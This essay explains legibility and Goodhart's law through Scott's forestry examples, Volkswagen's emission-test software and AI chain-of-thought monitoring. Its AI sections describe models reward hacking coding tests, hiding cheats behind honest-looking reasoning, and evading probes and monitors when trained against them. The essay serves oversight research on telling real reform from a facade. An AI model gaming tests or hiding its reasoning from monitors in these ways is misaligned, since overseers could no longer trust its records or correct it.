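# Facade or real change: what happens when a complex system is made legible

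## What it means to make a system legible

A system is legible when an outside overseer can read it in standard, comparable terms. Governments make farmland legible with registers and maps. AI developers now try to make language models legible by measuring their internal activity, or by reading the reasoning the models write before answering. In each case, the overseer looks at a record that stands for what actually happens, such as who farms the field or how the model arrived at its answer.

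Suppose the owner of twelve bicycle workshops tells the mechanics to log every repair on a standard form, with a box to tick after a brake check. A year later, nearly every box is ticked. The mechanics may now be checking brakes they used to ignore, because the form reminds them. In that case, the process has changed to fit the record (reshaping). Or they may be ticking the boxes at closing time and repairing bicycles as they always did, in which case the record has improved but the process hasn't changed (a facade). The owner sees only the forms, so cannot tell which has happened.

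### Scott's account of legibility

The political scientist James C. Scott gave "legible" its present sense in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a book about why large government schemes to improve human life have so often failed. *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), his later essay for Cato Unbound, summarises the argument. It begins with pre-modern officials, who had only a vague idea of how many people lived in their territory, what those people owned or how much they harvested. Units such as the bushel and the ell varied from place to place, and local elites kept things obscure to defend against demands from above. Because officials did not know what a district could provide, they sometimes demanded so much that people fled or revolted, and at other times raised fewer men and less money than they could have.

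Scott's smallest example is a road in Connecticut between the towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, so residents of each town know from the name where it goes, which is what they most want to know about it. But several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so when somebody has an accident, an ambulance dispatcher has to ask which one the caller means. On the state's maps the road is Route 77, a number that no other state road has. Strangers can use the number to find the right road, although it is less informative to residents than the old names.

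Surnames have a similar history. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no permanent family name, and their neighbours could identify them by a given name plus a trade or a father's name. In 1427 the Florentine state tried to record the names, wealth, land and ages of its inhabitants. About a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside, so second names were roughly as common as the state's administration was strong. The census failed, largely because Tuscans understood its purpose and were slow to cooperate. But over the following centuries officials across Europe made permanent surnames compulsory and people adopted them, so the registers helped create the names they recorded.

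Any such scheme works by leaving things out. Scott compares it to tunnel vision, because officials focus on one feature, usually the one that yields revenue, and lose sight of the rest. In the forests of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, that feature was saleable timber, and foresters later replanted the woods to match their statistical tables.

Much of what drops out is practical local knowledge, which Scott calls by the Greek word *mētis*. This is the skill people acquire by doing something in one place for a long time, and they can seldom write it down in full. The book's example is the work-to-rule strike, in which employees do exactly what the rulebook requires and nothing more, and work slows to a crawl because the rulebook never described how the job got done. A mechanic who can hear that a bearing is about to fail also has this kind of knowledge, and the repair form has nowhere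 to record it.

The political scientist David Laitin, who admired Scott's book, complained that its evidence was selective, since an author free to choose from all of history can always find cases that fit. Other critics pointed out that legibility often does what its makers want. The political theorist Jacob T. Levy, replying to Scott's essay in Cato Unbound (2010), stressed that planners reshape society until they can know it, and often learn much of what they need for administrative purposes. In two other replies, Donald Boudreaux argued that standard information lets strangers do business over long distances, and Brad DeLong argued that a state cannot protect people it cannot see. Because legibility often works, objections to it should rest on what it does to the process in a given case.

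### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It leaves open whether the process being measured also changes, and in which direction. If the owner of the workshops starts to pay a bonus for ticked brake boxes, the ticks become weaker evidence of brake checks, but the mechanics could be checking far more brakes than they used to, or none at all.

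In the late 1790s, under the Directory, France began to tax houses by their number of windows and doors. The number of openings was a good guide to a house's size, and an assessor could count them from the street. Peasants then built and renovated their houses with as few openings as possible. The treasury could recover its losses by charging more per opening, but Scott writes that the damage to rural people's health lasted more than a century. France abolished the tax only in 1917.

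The tax changed the houses as well as the record. The houses were darker, and the assessor's count of windows was still correct, but the size of the house, which the count stood for, had not changed. We therefore have to name the process before we can judge whether it has changed to fit its record. An overseer who cares about windows would judge the same tax differently from one who cares about wealth.

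### Language models and the records people take from them

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a high probability to "Paris". It produces longer text by choosing a word, adding it and repeating. Developers set up a training procedure that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good, rather than writing the rules by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. The paper surveys interpretability, the effort to find out what models have learned and why they behave as they do.

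The model computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, between the incoming text and the prediction. A person who prints them out gets thousands of unlabeled decimals for each word. That person is in nearly the same position as Scott's official in the village, because the information exists in a form that works for the system but is useless to a stranger.

A *probe* is one way to read a model's internal activations. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes a probe as a small auxiliary predictor, often linear, that decodes a labelled property from an internal vector. To build a probe for falsehood, a researcher might run a thousand true and a thousand false statements through a model and store the activations z from one layer. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w·z + b is high for false statements and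 low for true ones. The language model's own weights stay frozen. A probe that works shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers still have to think carefully about what they can conclude from its presence.

The *chain of thought* (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before it answers, is easier to read because it is ordinary text. If a train leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes, a model asked for the arrival time may first write that 95 minutes is one hour and 35 minutes, that an hour after 14:40 is 15:40, and that 35 minutes more makes 16:15. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why such text can be informative. On hard tasks, a transformer, the usual model design, has to use the text as working memory, because a sufficiently long series of dependent steps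 cannot fit into the computation behind a single word. On easier tasks, models could often do without the text but tend to reason in writing anyway. Researchers have found models writing "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Even so, the text is an incomplete account of the computation, and it may leave out the part that an overseer most needs.

The two kinds of record also differ in who produces them. Scott observes that an official with no map of his own depends on a local guide, who can mislead him. A chain of thought is roughly like the guide's account, because it comes from the model under inspection. A probe is the overseer's own instrument, though a much narrower one.

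A *monitor* is a person or program that reads such records, or the model's actions, to catch misconduct. The monitor is now often another language model, which reviews an AI agent's actions, its chain of thought or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). It might stop an agent that is about to delete a customer's files without permission. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor oversaw a strong agent better when it could read the agent's chain of thought. The UK government's AI Security Institute defines *monitorability* as the degree to which overseers can tell from actions, outputs and other evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended (*The monitorability of frontier AI systems*, 2026).

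### Reading a signal and training on it

Developers shape a finished model's habits largely through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, and a program or a person gives each attempt a score, called the *reward*. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For a programming task, the reward might be 1 if the code passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails.

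Left to itself this can carry a model a long way from where it started, so developers often charge a price for drift. The usual version is *KL regularisation*, after the mathematicians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model),

where β sets the price. The KL term is the average, over what the new model writes, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero when the two models agree. Take a starting model that answers "yes" to some question half the time and "no" half the time, and suppose training moves it to "yes" in 90% of cases. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With β at 0.1 the shift costs about 0.04 points of reward, and it pays only if it earns more than that.

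The penalty discourages all large changes, including honest improvements. Its effect also depends on where developers apply it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) applies a related penalty, a chi-squared divergence, to changes in the outputs that follow a given chain of thought. This penalizes a model for keeping its old phrases but attaching new meanings to them.

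Most of the AI evidence depends on the distinction between reading a signal and training on it. An owner who leafs through the repair forms is reading a signal, while one who pays by the tick is doing the equivalent of training on it. Suppose a probe for deception flags 40 answers in a thousand. If the developer passes those 40 to a human reviewer, the model doesn't change and the probe stays as accurate as before. If the developer instead subtracts the probe's score from the reward, training adjusts the weights to favour lower scores. If the probe then flags only five answers in a thousand, the model may be deceiving less, or it may be deceiving as often as before with activations that the probe no longer detects. The lower count is consistent with both explanations. Neither requires the model to intend anything, because training reinforces whatever raised the reward.

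Chains of thought are normally read rather than trained to be readable. Korbak and colleagues note that when the reward depends only on the final result, training treats the reasoning text much as it treats activations. It shapes the text only through the text's contribution to a good answer, so the text may show things that developers would penalise in the answer itself. Anwar and colleagues find the same fact less reassuring. Because training shapes the chain of thought to earn reward rather than to inform a monitor, nothing guarantees that the details a monitor needs will survive.

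The distinction is also less clear than the probe example suggests. Korbak and colleagues list several ways that training can put pressure on a chain of thought even when nobody scores it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that look good may also change its reasoning. If developers use a monitor to find faulty training tasks, fix them and train again, over several rounds they also select for models whose reasoning doesn't trigger the monitor. Similarly, an owner who never pays for ticks but fires the mechanics with the untidiest forms still selects for mechanics who fill in their forms neatly.

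The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends in its issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that companies, all else equal, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". It adds that process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps as well as good answers, might make models safer and might be worth a loss of monitorability. Leaving chains of thought alone doesn't keep them informative either. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some changes of architecture make models better at reasoning without writing out steps, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI measured only imperfect proxies, but it expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable. In the UK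 institute's tests of new models, Taylor and colleagues saw many of the properties that monitorability depends on weaken, some faster than they had expected.

That gives developers a reason to train for legibility directly, as Anwar and colleagues propose. It also makes an old administrative problem urgent in AI development. When an overseer attaches rewards or penalties to a record, sometimes the process changes to fit the record and sometimes only the record improves. Which happens when developers train AI models on interpretability signals or on the models' written reasoning?

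## Four outcomes, and how to tell them apart

When a record improves, the overseer needs to find out whether the process changed and whether the record still tracks it. Any combination of answers is possible, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose the mechanics in the bicycle workshops at first check the brakes on half of the bicycles, and their forms are too patchy for the owner to know this. The owner then demands a ticked box for every brake check.

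| Outcome | Does the process change? | Does the record track it? | In the workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | No | Yes | Mechanics still check half the brakes and tick half the boxes |
| Reshaping | Yes | Yes | Mechanics check nearly all the brakes and tick nearly all the boxes |
| Facade | No | No | Mechanics still check half the brakes but tick nearly all the boxes |
| Hidden change | Yes | No | Mechanics move hurried jobs off the books, where no form exists, and tick nearly all the boxes on the rest |

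Exposure produces the worst-looking forms, although the owner has learned the truth from them. The other three outcomes produce forms that look the same.

The facade is the best known of the four outcomes. Sociologists call lasting gaps of this kind inside organisations decoupling. In a hidden change, the process changes in order to stay out of the overseer's sight. People can do this intentionally, but for an AI model "in order to" is only shorthand for what training has reinforced.

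### Revelation and replacement

Anwar and colleagues draw a related distinction for chains of thought. They consider a model that often cheats on programming tasks by writing code that passes the tests it can see without solving the problem, while its reasoning reads like an honest attempt. That reasoning could become a better guide to the code in two ways. Under *revelation*, the model keeps cheating but describes the cheat in its reasoning, which is a case of exposure. Under *replacement*, the model shifts to ordinary reasoning followed by correct code. This is a case of reshaping, because the model's code now matches the honest attempt that its reasoning already resembled.

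The paper illustrates this with a toy model that labels each attempt with two digits. The first is 1 if the reasoning describes a cheat, and the second is 1 if the code contains one. A concealed cheat is (0,1), an openly described cheat is (1,1), and an honest solution is (0,0). In the remaining case, (1,0), the reasoning describes a cheat that the code never carries out. Revelation moves probability from (0,1) to (1,1), and replacement moves it from (0,1) to (0,0).

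Which of these happens depends partly on the starting model and on the penalty the developer chooses. If training can only make existing habits more or less common, replacement requires a model that sometimes solves the problem honestly, and revelation requires one that sometimes describes its cheats. A penalty on changes in the overall mix of outputs keeps the amount of cheating near its starting level, which favours revelation. The chi-squared penalty that Anwar and colleagues use restricts only what follows a given chain of thought, so it allows both outcomes. Their training objective favours neither, so a developer can't tell from a rise in monitorability alone whether the model now cheats less.

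The toy model's cells describe single attempts, while the four outcomes describe a change between two dates. Revelation and replacement are both kinds of improvement. A model has a facade, and neither kind of improvement, if its attempts stay in the concealed cell while its reasoning becomes more polished.

### Performativity and looping effects

Two older ideas address part of the same subject. Economic sociologists use *performativity* for the power of a theory to change what it describes. Newton's laws did not change how apples fall, but the sociologist Michel Callon argues that a formula for pricing financial contracts can change markets, according to Uskali Mäki's *Saving Austin from MacKenzie*.

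The standard example resembles reshaping. It concerns options, contracts that give their holders the right to buy or sell something at a set price. In a 2003 history of the Chicago Board Options Exchange, Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo found that option pricing theory came to fit prices because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, and because traders used the theory to profit from price differences, not because it had discovered existing price patterns.

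But performativity is a much broader idea. MacKenzie (2006) writes in *Is Economics Performative?* that to call economics performative is to argue that it does things as well as describing them. The French window tax would count as performative whether or not the number of windows remained a good guide to the size of a house. Performativity therefore depends on whether the process changed, not on whether the record still tracks it. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford use the title term for cases where using a model creates phenomena at odds with the model. In these cases, the process has changed and the description no longer fits, even if nobody has hidden anything.

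The philosopher Ian Hacking described *looping effects* in *Making Up People*, an essay for the London Review of Books (2006). Experts classify people, the classification changes them, and those changes then alter the classification. Hacking calls people who change in this way "moving targets". For example, around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality. The first patients had two or three personalities each, but within a decade the average was 17, and psychiatrists added the new symptoms to the standard description.

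In reshaping, the process moves towards a fixed standard, but in a looping effect the standard changes too, so records from different years may not measure the same thing. Hacking cites an early count in the London district of Camberwell that found 4.5 cases of autism per 10,000 children, and an American survey reported in 2006 that found 57. Researchers disagreed about whether autism had become more common, or whether doctors had widened the definition and grown more alert to it. An overseer who revises the brake form every year will have similar trouble interpreting the trend in ticks.

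### How much a record reveals

It would be convenient to tell the four outcomes apart with a single number for how closely the record and the output go together. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, study the natural candidate, *conditional mutual information*. Write X for the prompt, Z for the record (here a chain of thought) and O for the output. Then

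I(O;Z|X) = H(O|X) − H(O|X,Z),

where H is entropy, the average uncertainty measured in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the output for someone who has seen only the prompt. The second is what remains after that person has read the record too. For an event that happens with probability p, the entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy and a certainty has none.

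For a single prompt, X is fixed. Let O be whether the system cheats, and let the record be either "cheating" or "clean". Suppose the system cheats half the time and the record is right 90% of the time, whether or not the system cheated. Before reading the record, an overseer has 1 bit of uncertainty about O. Afterwards, there is still a 10% chance that the record is wrong, which leaves h(0.1) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The record therefore provides 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about O.

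If the record becomes a facade that always shows "clean" while the system still cheats half the time, reading it doesn't change the reader's estimate of whether the system cheated, so the mutual information between the record and the cheating is 0.

Finally, suppose the system really reforms. It cheats 1% of the time, and the record is as accurate as before. In a thousand attempts, the record correctly marks 9 of the 10 cheats as cheating and wrongly marks 99 of the 990 honest attempts, for a total of 108. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so we can calculate it from the uncertainty about the record as h(0.108) − h(0.1), or about 0.025 bits.

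| Case | How often the system cheats | Record | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible cheating | 50% | Right 90% of the time | 0.531 |
| Facade | 50% | Always "clean" | 0 |
| Reform | 1% | Right 90% of the time | 0.025 |

The reformed system scores almost as low as the facade, and far below the system that openly cheats half the time. Its record is as accurate as ever, but there is now very little cheating to reveal. If it stopped cheating altogether, its score would be exactly 0. The number of flags wouldn't distinguish it from a facade either, because a facade that flagged 108 in a thousand attempts at random would have the same count.

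Prediction accuracy doesn't distinguish the reform from the facade either. The information-theory paper defines a record's *uplift* as the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads the record, minus the accuracy of an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt. When the system cheats half the time, the 90%-accurate record raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, an uplift of 40 points. After the reform, a monitor that always guesses "honest" is right 99% of the time. Even when the record indicates cheating, the chance of a real cheat is only 9 in 108, so "honest" is still the best guess and the uplift is zero, the same as under the facade.

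An overseer could instead divide the mutual information by the most that any record could supply, which is one bit for a system that cheats half the time and 0.081 bits for one that cheats 1% of the time. This clearly separates the reformed system, which scores 0.31, from the facade, which scores 0. But to calculate the divisor, the overseer must already know how often the system really cheats, which is what they are trying to find out.

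In practice Anwar and colleagues avoid having to label each output as a cheat or not. They let O be the whole text of the output, and estimate how much more probable that text is given its own chain of thought than given others written for the same prompt. This is cheap, but it counts information of every kind. If Y is the property that the overseer cares about, such as whether the code cheats, then

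I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y).

The second term on the right covers everything else the reasoning reveals about the output. A chain of thought might predict how a program is laid out and which names it uses without revealing whether it cheats. So positive mutual information between reasoning and output is necessary for uplift but not sufficient, as the paper proves. Mutual information also doesn't depend on what the words mean. As Anwar and colleagues note, a record that reads "clean" exactly when the system cheats, and "cheating" exactly when it doesn't, has as much mutual information as a perfect one.

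Grading the record alone can't distinguish reform from a facade. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model score chains of thought for whether a person could follow them and whether they contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Five leading models of the time scored above 95% on both measures on hard problems. They note that nobody can yet directly measure whether a chain of thought reflects a model's internal process, and they leave to separate evaluations whether the reasoning matches the output. A facade could score well on both measures, so the overseer has to check the process independently. There are three main ways to do so.

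### Comparing the record with a held-out check

The most direct way to tell the outcomes apart is to measure the process with something that was never a target or a training signal. In their programming tasks, Anwar and colleagues show the model two tests, base its reward only on whether its code passes them, and keep a third test hidden. If the task is to find the largest number in a list, a program that solves the problem will pass all three tests, while one that just stores the two expected answers will pass only the two visible ones.

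The owner of the workshops could do the same by having a stranger bring in bicycles with loosened brake cables and counting how many come back fixed. If mechanics tick the box on 95% of these bicycles but fix the cable on only 50%, the forms are a facade.

A held-out check covers only part of the process. A program might pass the hidden test and still fail in a case nobody tested, and mechanics who are careful with cables may neglect brake pads. The check also stops being held out once people are rewarded for passing it. If the owner pays mechanics a bonus for every loosened cable they catch, they will learn to look for loosened cables.

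### Altering the record

An overseer can also change the record and see whether the system's behavior changes to match. This shows whether the system uses the record or the record only describes it. Suppose a mechanic works from a job sheet, and the owner adds "check the gears" to it. If the gears then get checked, the sheet guides the work. If the mechanic only filled in a form at closing time, changing the form would not affect the repairs.

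Chains of thought suit this test well because the model writes them before its answer and researchers can edit them. Anwar and colleagues cut the text short and measured how far the probabilities of different outcomes shifted. They also swapped chains of thought between a programming model whose reasoning had become a poor guide to its code and a copy they had retrained to restore the link. Working from its own reasoning, the original model wrote truly correct programs 12.0% of the time. With the copy's reasoning, it did so 47.6% of the time, almost matching the 48.2% that the copy achieved from the same text. The reasoning therefore shaped the code and accounted for nearly all of the copy's advantage.

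A negative result is harder to interpret. If a system ignores changes to its record, the record doesn't drive the process, but it may still be accurate, and the overseer needs another check to find out. Painting a different number on a thermometer won't warm the room, even if the original reading was correct. Similarly, Anwar and colleagues found that, on a set of safety questions, retraining made the reasoning a better guide to the answers without any measured increase in its influence over them.

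### Withdrawing the inspection

Some systems behave well only while someone is inspecting them. To detect this, the overseer has to remove the signs of inspection but keep measuring. The best-documented example comes from the car industry.

American regulators test a new car's emissions in a laboratory, where the car follows a published sequence of speeds on a set of rollers called a dynamometer. Volkswagen's plea agreement with the US Department of Justice (2017) describes how the company passed. In 2006 its managers realised that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet strict new limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough American buyers. Their engineers wrote software that recognised the official speed sequence. During a test the car ran in what they called "dyno" mode and met the limit. On the road it ran in "street" mode, which weakened the emission controls and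 let nitrogen oxides rise to as much as 35 times the limit.

The laboratory readings were correct. A car in dyno mode was clean, so no amount of care with the rollers or instruments would have exposed the problem.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on highways, in cities and on hills. One car exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by a factor of 15 to 35, and another by 5 to 20. In the laboratory, the same two cars had emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, below the limit of about 0.043. The study didn't name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that both cars were Volkswagens.

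Two details suggest that harder driving conditions on the road don't fully explain the difference from the laboratory results. The third car stayed at or below the standard on every route except the hilly one, where it exceeded the standard about tenfold. And the road tests began with warm engines, while the laboratory cycle includes a cold start, which normally raises emissions. Still, tests of three cars could not establish why two of them behaved so differently. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the vehicles they had tested, and regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than a year while the company offered other explanations. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, after the agencies demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. In *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*,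 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) puts the number of cars with such software at about 590,000.

If the process is what cars emit on the road, this was a facade, because the software improved the test result without reducing road emissions. A later episode looks more like a hidden change. Around 2012, parts began to fail in some customers' cars. Engineers suspected that these cars were staying in dyno mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. According to the Department of Justice, they changed the software so that cars started in street mode, and added a function that monitored the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a laboratory test. If the engineers' diagnosis was right, the update increased those cars' emissions on the road without worsening their laboratory results.

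A return to old habits doesn't always mean that the improvement was fake. Suppose the mechanics check every brake while the owner visits each week, and stop when the visits stop. The bicycles they repaired in those weeks had sound brakes, so the process did change, but only temporarily. To tell this from a facade, the owner needs to test bicycles that left the workshops during those weeks when nobody was watching. Volkswagen's cars were a facade because they polluted more on the road than their certificates implied, even in the years when they were passing their tests.

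### A pupil drilled for an exam

A pupil practises past papers for three months, and their mathematics mark rises from 55 to 80. The mark is the record, and the pupil's ability to do mathematics is the process. The teacher also sets unfamiliar problems on the same topics before and after this practice, and marks them on the same scale.

If the score on the unfamiliar problems also rises from 55 to 80, the drilling taught mathematics, which is reshaping. If it stays at 55, the pupil has learned the papers and the higher mark is a facade. If it was 80 all along, because the pupil knew the mathematics but kept misreading the layout of the exam, drilling has made the mark more accurate, which is exposure. If it falls to 45, because the pupil gave up studying and practised copying from a neighbour unseen, that is a hidden change. The exam mark is the same in every case. A held-out check needs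 a baseline, because reshaping and exposure both finish at 80, and a teacher who sets the unfamiliar problems only at the end can't tell them apart.

The teacher could also alter a line of the pupil's written working and ask the pupil to carry on from there. If the new answer follows from the altered line, that suggests the pupil relies on the working. A pupil who still gives the original answer may have memorised it, or may have noticed the change and corrected it, and the teacher would have to ask which. The teacher could also give an unannounced quiz the next term to see how the pupil does without inspection, although a lower score might reflect forgetting.

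One objection to the scheme is that every real case is a mixture of outcomes. Most drilled pupils learn some mathematics and some tricks. In the programming experiment described above, Anwar and colleagues found signs of both routes. The model shifted mainly towards honest solutions, and its remaining cheats became easier to detect.

Mixtures of these outcomes are common, but an overseer can often estimate the proportions. If the exam mark rises by 25 points and the score on unfamiliar problems rises by 10, about two-fifths of the improvement carried over. This estimate assumes the two sets of problems are equally hard, which the teacher can check by giving both to pupils who weren't drilled.

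Some mixtures come from averaging over unlike cases. Eleven of the twelve workshops may have started to check every brake while the twelfth only ticks boxes. The average looks like a nearly complete reform, but most of the accidents will come from the twelfth workshop, and the owner needs separate results for each workshop to identify it. Other mixtures come from not specifying which process is meant, as with the window tax. If drilling greatly improves students' algebra on the syllabus but not their general mathematical reasoning, a teacher who cares about the syllabus has seen reshaping, while one who cares about general reasoning has seen a facade.

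## Scientific forestry in Germany and Mexico

German state forestry is the standard example of reshaping. In the late eighteenth century, foresters drew up tables that described a simplified forest, and over the next hundred years foresters planted forests that fitted the tables. Mexican officials in the 1990s also had detailed rules and forms, but their records on fire and firewood barely reflected what people did in the woods.

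### Counting the trees

German woods were in poor condition when the Seven Years' War ended in 1763. Henry Lowood's chapter in *The Quantifying Spirit in the 18th Century* (Frängsmyr, Heilbron and Rider, 1990) cites a survey of the Palatinate that found some woods so thin that a bird could hardly fly from one tree to the next. Wood heated homes and fueled ironworks, and selling it brought in much of a prince's income. Officials trained in the "cameral sciences", the German university subject of state finance and administration, wanted to know how much wood the prince owned and how much he could sell each year.

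The older method divided the forest by area. If trees took 100 years to mature, the forester marked out 100 equal plots and cut one a year. This worked reasonably well for underwood, which people cut every few years. But stands of tall old timber varied so much that equal plots gave unequal harvests, and officials could not base their budgets on them.

Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, a forest inspector in Saxony, counted trees instead. His assistants walked through the forest side by side, a few yards apart, carrying nails in several colours, one for each size of tree. Each man judged the size of every tree he passed and marked it with the matching nail. In the evening they counted the nails they had left. An assistant who set out with 300 red nails and came back with 180 had passed 120 trees of the red size. If n is the number of trees in a size class and v is the wood in a typical tree of that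 class, the standing wood is

n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + n₃v₃ + …

Beckmann took v from experience. Carl Christoph Oettelt, a surveyor, calculated it by treating a tree as a cone, whose volume is πr²h/3. A tree 30 metres tall and 40 centimetres thick at the base would contain about 1.26 cubic metres of wood. Foresters had commonly valued a tree in proportion to its diameter, but by this formula a tree twice as thick and equally tall contains four times as much wood.

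Merchants bought firewood in stacks, which are partly air. Oettelt chopped up a stack of about 110 cubic feet, measured the pieces and found that 14 to 18 cubic feet of it had been gaps. Carl Wilhelm Hennert put wood in a box, filled the box with water and subtracted the volume of the water from that of the box to get the volume of the wood.

Foresters collected such results in "experience tables", which listed how much wood a standard tree, or *Normalbaum*, held at a given height and girth. One such standard tree was a sixty-year-old pine on good soil. A forester could now measure a few sample plots and multiply instead of visiting every tree. Heinrich Cotta, who ran a forestry school, trained foresters to recall the right table entry when they saw a tree.

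Cotta assumed that the differences between individual trees would cancel out in the total. Random differences do, but if all the pines in a district are 10% slimmer than the standard pine, every estimate there will be too high, and measuring more plots with the same table won't correct the error. According to Lowood, the tables generally ignored regional variation.

### Planting a forest to fit the table

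A table of standard trees is more accurate when the trees are more alike. According to Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, foresters cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted large tracts at the same time in straight rows. Over several decades, Cotta's plan for one forest turned an irregular patchwork into a grid of age classes. The layout also let foresters schedule cutting so that older stands sheltered younger ones from the wind.

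Foresters favoured the Norway spruce, which is hardy, grows fast and sells well. They first planted it to restore exhausted mixed woods, but the first crop made so much money that few went back to mixed planting.

The forester could reshape the forest because he chose the seed, the spacing and the year of felling, and because trees don't change their behaviour when someone measures them. Scott contrasts them with taxpayers, who could run away, evade the tax or revolt. When the crew felled a stand, the stacked wood also showed whether the forester's estimate had been right, though he might have retired by then.

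The early gains were large. The new forests reversed the decline in the wood supply, earned more per hectare and were ready to cut sooner. An unskilled crew could manage them by following a few written rules, and foresters could test a fertiliser on one stand and compare the result with a nearly identical stand beside it. Forestry schools in France and the United States adopted the German methods. Peasants lost the grazing, food and medicines that the old woods had provided, but the timber accounts did not include these.

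### How good is the evidence for the decline?

Scott writes that the damage became obvious only after foresters had planted a second generation of conifers. He puts the loss of production at 20 to 30%. He relies mainly on Lowood for the history of the tables, but the 20 to 30% figure comes from a 1968 publication by Richard Plochmann on forestry in West Germany, which Scott quotes secondhand from Chris Maser's *The Redesigned Forest* (1988).

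In the quoted passage, Plochmann explains how pure spruce degraded the soil. Spruce roots are shallow, but the first generation could follow the deep channels left by the roots of earlier broadleaved trees and feed on the mild humus those trees had built up. By the second generation, the soil had become more compact and the roots stayed near the surface. Spruce needles rot slowly, so a layer of raw humus formed, and its acids leached the soil. Over two or three generations, the land dropped by one or two site classes, the grades foresters use for the quality of growing land. Plochmann equates that drop with the 20 to 30% loss.

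The passage calls the drop "a well known and frequently observed fact" but gives neither dates nor the number of stands. Scott says he confirmed the pattern with David Smith, a forestry professor at Yale. The figure is therefore an expert's summary of what German foresters had seen, not a measured average for all German forests.

Franz Heske, whom Lowood quotes, gave a much more favorable verdict. Writing for American foresters in 1938, he praised a century of management that had turned depleted woods into well-managed forests with steadily increasing yields. The two verdicts can both be true because they use different baselines. Suppose a ruined wood yields 50 units, the first spruce crop 100 and the second 75. The second crop is then 50% above the ruined wood but 25% below the first crop. Timing also matters, because a single crop could take eighty years to mature. If foresters planted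 spruce in 1840 and felled it in 1920, the second crop was at most 18 years old when Heske wrote.

Scott himself concedes that foresters did not carry out the plan in full. Storms, insects, fire and uneven ground disrupted it, and villagers kept grazing animals, stealing firewood and making charcoal in the forests. Scott and Lowood both rely heavily on what foresters wrote for other foresters. Textbooks and model plans are good evidence of what the profession intended but weaker evidence of what a forest guard tolerated in a remote valley, so their accounts may understate the gap between plan and practice.

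German foresters noticed the problems with mathematical forestry earlier than a reader of Scott might expect. Lowood reports that natural disasters, which he blames largely on strict monoculture, provoked resistance to it. By the end of the nineteenth century, he writes, Karl Gayer and others were calling for a return to natural diversity. Scott mentions this opposition only in a footnote, where he says the early success of mathematical forestry drowned it out.

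The drive for legibility also does not fully explain the decline. Plochmann names two conditions that weaken a tree: planting it in a pure stand and planting it outside its natural habitat. The second condition applied widely. Oosthoek and Hölzl recount in *Managing Northern Europe's Forests* that the spruce and pine forests of the north retreated into northern Scandinavia after the ice age, and mixed woodland came to dominate further south. Foresters also chose spruce because it was profitable. A private owner with no interest in tables might have planted the same tree, and Scott says that commercial and bureaucratic logic coincided here. It is therefore hard to say how much of the damage came from the wish to make forests legible to officials.

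Scott also says that the word *Waldsterben*, "forest death", entered German to describe the worst cases. He gives no source, and the claim is misleading because Germans used the word mostly in the 1980s, about damage that many scientists then attributed to air pollution.

### An accurate record of a weakening forest

None of this makes the German forest a facade, because a forester who measured a poor second crop would have found and recorded less wood. The table still showed how much timber was standing, as officials had designed it to, but not whether the soil could produce as much again.

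Cotta treated the standing trees as capital and their growth as interest, so a prudent owner would cut only the interest. But if Plochmann is right, part of the first crop's growth came out of the soil, which Cotta did not count as capital. An owner could therefore balance the books every year while depleting soil that had taken centuries to build up.

A held-out check on the timber would not have exposed the problem, because the wood really was there. To find it, the forester had to suspect beforehand that something else mattered, such as the soil or the number of insect species, and measure that. He also needed patience, since Scott reckons that three crops could take two hundred years, or the working lives of perhaps six foresters.

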